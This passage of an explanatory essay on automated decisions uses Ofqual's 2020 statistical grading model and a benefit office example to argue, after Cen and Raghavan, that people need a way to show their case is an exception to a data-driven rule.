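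A sensible rule would combine the two measurements, so that the software decides a claim only if one outcome is clear and the 20th neighbour is close enough, and abstains otherwise. This would catch the woman on the boat if the record describes her correctly, but it would miss the claimant in hospital and any unusual claimant who looks ordinary on the form.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to find another way to grade GCSEs, which pupils normally take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which decide university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade in each subject and ranked the pupils. A statistical model then set most of the final grades.

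Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the model worked. It started with the grades that earlier pupils at the same school had got in the subject, over three years in the worked example. It then adjusted them for how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, compared with their predecessors:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

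Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got a given grade or better. The model used national results to estimate the share expected from earlier exam performance, for this year's pupils (q) and for the past ones (p). The factor r is the proportion of pupils with records of those earlier exams, in whichever of the two groups it was lower.

In Ofqual's example, a school had 89 past pupils and 35 current ones. For the top grade, A*, the calculation was

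6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9 per cent

This is 2.8 pupils out of 35, so the three whom the teachers ranked highest got an A*. The model predicted that 3.1 per cent would fail, which is about one pupil, so the pupil ranked last failed, regardless of the grade the teachers had estimated. A final adjustment then shifted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

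The model treated an exceptional pupil at a weak school as part of the group. In the subject Ofqual used as its example, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth by earlier results got an A*. Suppose nobody at a certain school had got one in three years, and this year's pupils were like earlier ones except for one girl in the top tenth. She adds about 0.36 to the school's expected number of A*s. Under Ofqual's formula, the pupil ranked first gets an A* only if the expected number is at least 0.5, so she misses it before the national adjustment, even if she is the best candidate in the country. With two such pupils, the expected number is 0.72, and the one ranked higher gets the grade.

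The teachers may well have known how good she was and estimated an A*. The exam boards had this estimate on file, but the model gave it no weight unless the class was small.

### Small classes and the price of abstaining

Ofqual recognised that a school's history means little when a class is small, and for small classes the model partly or wholly abstained. It calculated an effective class size from this year's pupils and those in the historical data:

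n = 1 / (0.5 / n(now) + 0.5 / n(past))

Pupils got their teachers' grades if the effective class size, n, was below 5 or the school had no history in the subject. If n was above 15, grades came from the model alone. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n) / 10. A class of 6 at a school with 30 past pupils had n = 1 / (0.0833 + 0.0167) = 10, so the model's grades and the teachers' grades had equal weight. In the 2019 data, 18.5 per cent of A-level entries came from classes with an effective size of 15 or less.

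This was a reasonable response to thin evidence, but it held pupils in small and large classes to different standards, because teachers graded generously on average. If every pupil had received the teacher's grade, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual had simulated the effect beforehand, assuming that teachers gave 30 per cent of pupils a grade one step too high. In classical Greek, where classes are tiny, the share of A*s rose by 12.8 percentage points. Ofqual considered marking larger classes down to compensate but decided against it, because pupils in those classes would have received lower grades on account of generosity shown to others.

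### Why agreement with history hid the fault

An outlier check on these grades would have compared each pupil with earlier pupils at the same school. The girl who was given an A at a school that had never had an A* would have looked typical, because the model had set her grade to match the school's past results.

Ofqual's own tests were better than this because they compared the model's predictions for 2019 with real exam results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of pupils got a predicted grade within one grade of their actual result, leaving out classes of fewer than 10. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers would rank pupils correctly, and a figure like this is too coarse to reveal harm to a small group. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reports that Roger Taylor, then Ofqual's chair, said the problem of bright pupils at low-attaining schools affected about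 0.2 per cent of grades. A model could get all of those grades wrong and still be right 99.8 per cent of the time. Taylor also said that Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades to change, and so relied on appeals.

The teachers' estimates might have narrowed the search. The calculated grade differed from the estimate by two or more grades in 3.6 per cent of cases. With about 733,000 A-level entries, as in 2019, that would be about 26,000 grades, and 0.2 per cent would be about 1,500. Even if all 1,500 were among the 26,000, only one in 18 of the grades reviewed would have needed changing for this reason. Exam boards could have started with pupils who were ranked first and whose teachers had estimated a grade that nobody at the school had achieved recently.

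The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading models used in all four parts of the United Kingdom, found that the regulators had checked their results largely in aggregate. People reviewed few individual grades before results day. The review argues that concern over large gaps between teachers' grades and calculated grades was predictable and that quality assurance should have covered such cases, though it acknowledges that time was short. The regulators also tested whether gaps between social groups had widened, and found that they had not. Individual students could still have received seriously wrong grades, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group.

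The model lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Most of the affected pupils were not exceptions, and much of the public anger was about the whole method. Ofqual soon abandoned the model, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* records that exam boards awarded the teachers' grades instead, except where the calculated grade was higher.

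### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that cases like these call for a new legal right. Every data-driven rule is wrong for some people, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. Good average performance therefore doesn't justify assuming that the rule suits a particular person. Before causing serious harm, the decision-maker should take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, and should take more care when the possible harm is greater.

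They name three things to consider: individualization, which is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses; the uncertainty that remains however much information it uses; and the harm the decision would do. Their extreme example is a rule that uses everything knowable about a newborn baby to predict whether it will one day commit murder. Even then, too much remains uncertain to justify locking the child up for life.

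Human decision-makers make mistakes too, but Cen and Raghavan think people need special protection from mistakes made by software. A good applicant overlooked by one employer may still be hired by another, but not if they all use the same program and it rejects the applicant every time. An unusual benefit claimant has the same problem, since there is no other office to apply to and the software will give the same answer next month.

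A person invoking the right would show that the decision-maker had given too little thought to harm, individualization or uncertainty. The person would not need to prove that the decision was wrong, which is often impossible. For example, nobody can show that a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have taken excessive resources or hurt others disproportionately, and the person could then propose a workable alternative. The right does not guarantee a favourable result, and a rule can respect it and still make mistakes.

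One objection is that exceptions bring back the inconsistency that rules were supposed to remove. *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* makes a version of this case for statistical grading, saying that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade and that relying on them alone might make social disadvantage worse. Meehl's work also supports this objection, since statistical predictions did at least as well as clinicians in nearly all the studies he compared. People who are allowed to override a formula tend to find exceptions too often.

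In the example of the 300 missed interviews, suppose staff ask everyone for an explanation, accept all 9 genuine ones, and wrongly accept 5 per cent of the other 291. They correct 9 wrong refusals but create about 15 wrong approvals, so the number of errors rises. Those 15 claimants also get better treatment than 276 people in the same position, perhaps because they are better at telling a story. Exceptions reduce the number of errors here only if staff wrongly accept fewer than 9 of the 291, or about 3 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, though, exceptions can reduce total losses if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval. At the losses assumed earlier, $2,600 for a wrong refusal and $1,000 for a wrong approval, they prevent losses of $23,400 and cause losses of about $15,000.

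The objection is weaker where the exception rests on a real difference. Excusing a claimant who was in hospital and refusing one who forgot is consistent, because the two cases differ even though they look alike in the record. If staff write down the fact that justified each exception, the next claimant in hospital can get the same treatment, and the office can see whether one official grants far more exceptions than another.

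American sentencing law suggests that strict rules may only move discretion elsewhere. Legislators introduced mandatory sentences to make punishment more consistent, but Cen and Raghavan recount that power passed from judges to prosecutors, who determine the sentence by choosing the charge. Some juries refused to convict murderers who would automatically have been sentenced to death. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled out mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender. In a benefit office that allowed no exceptions, whoever designs the housing menu or picks a category from it would have similar power.

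### Letting people say that their case does not fit

A program can only use what is in the record, so some remedies have to come before the record is made or bypass it. The simplest is to add a question to the form, such as "Is there anything about your situation that these questions do not cover?", and let claimants answer in their own words. German tax returns have a similar field.

For such a field to be useful, an answer must stop the automatic decision, because a comment read only after the refusal changes nothing. A person should read the answer, since a program that sorts answers into standard categories would repeat the original mistake. The question should also be specific. Many people don't know that their case is unusual in a way the law recognises, so "Do you pay for your home in some way not listed here?" will probably prompt more people to mention mooring fees than a general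 invitation to comment.

The cost is manageable. If 3 per cent of the office's 100,000 claimants fill in the field and staff spend ten minutes on each, at $50 an hour, the work takes 500 hours and costs $25,000. If the answers prevent 100 wrong decisions, preventing each one costs $250, far less than the $6,000 or more it costs to find an error by random audit. These figures are assumptions, but an office can replace them with real ones by recording how many people use the field and how often it changes the outcome.

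Some claimants will not write anything, for the same reasons that many never appeal. They need to be able to phone or visit someone who can open their file and correct it. In England, Ofqual expected appeals to correct anomalous exam grades, but pupils' university plans depended on their grades the day they came out. An appeal that succeeds weeks later may come after the place has gone. A benefit claimant with rent due on Friday is in a similar position, so claimants should be able to reach a person before a refusal takes effect.

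Staff also need the power to take a case out of automation when they notice something odd, without waiting for a flag. If a whole category is clearly unsuitable, the office can exclude it in advance. Finnish law, for example, doesn't let software decide matters that need individual judgment. Ofqual similarly treated private candidates separately, because they take exams at a school that has not taught them and its past results are little help in predicting how they will do. It left them out when it calculated the school's grades, then gave each of them a grade consistent with those of the pupils ranked just above and below them.

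Ofqual could do this because everyone knew who the private candidates were. The strong pupil at a weak school did not belong to any such category. Her teachers could give her a grade and a rank, but they had no way to report that the school's past results were a poor guide to her and have someone look at her work.
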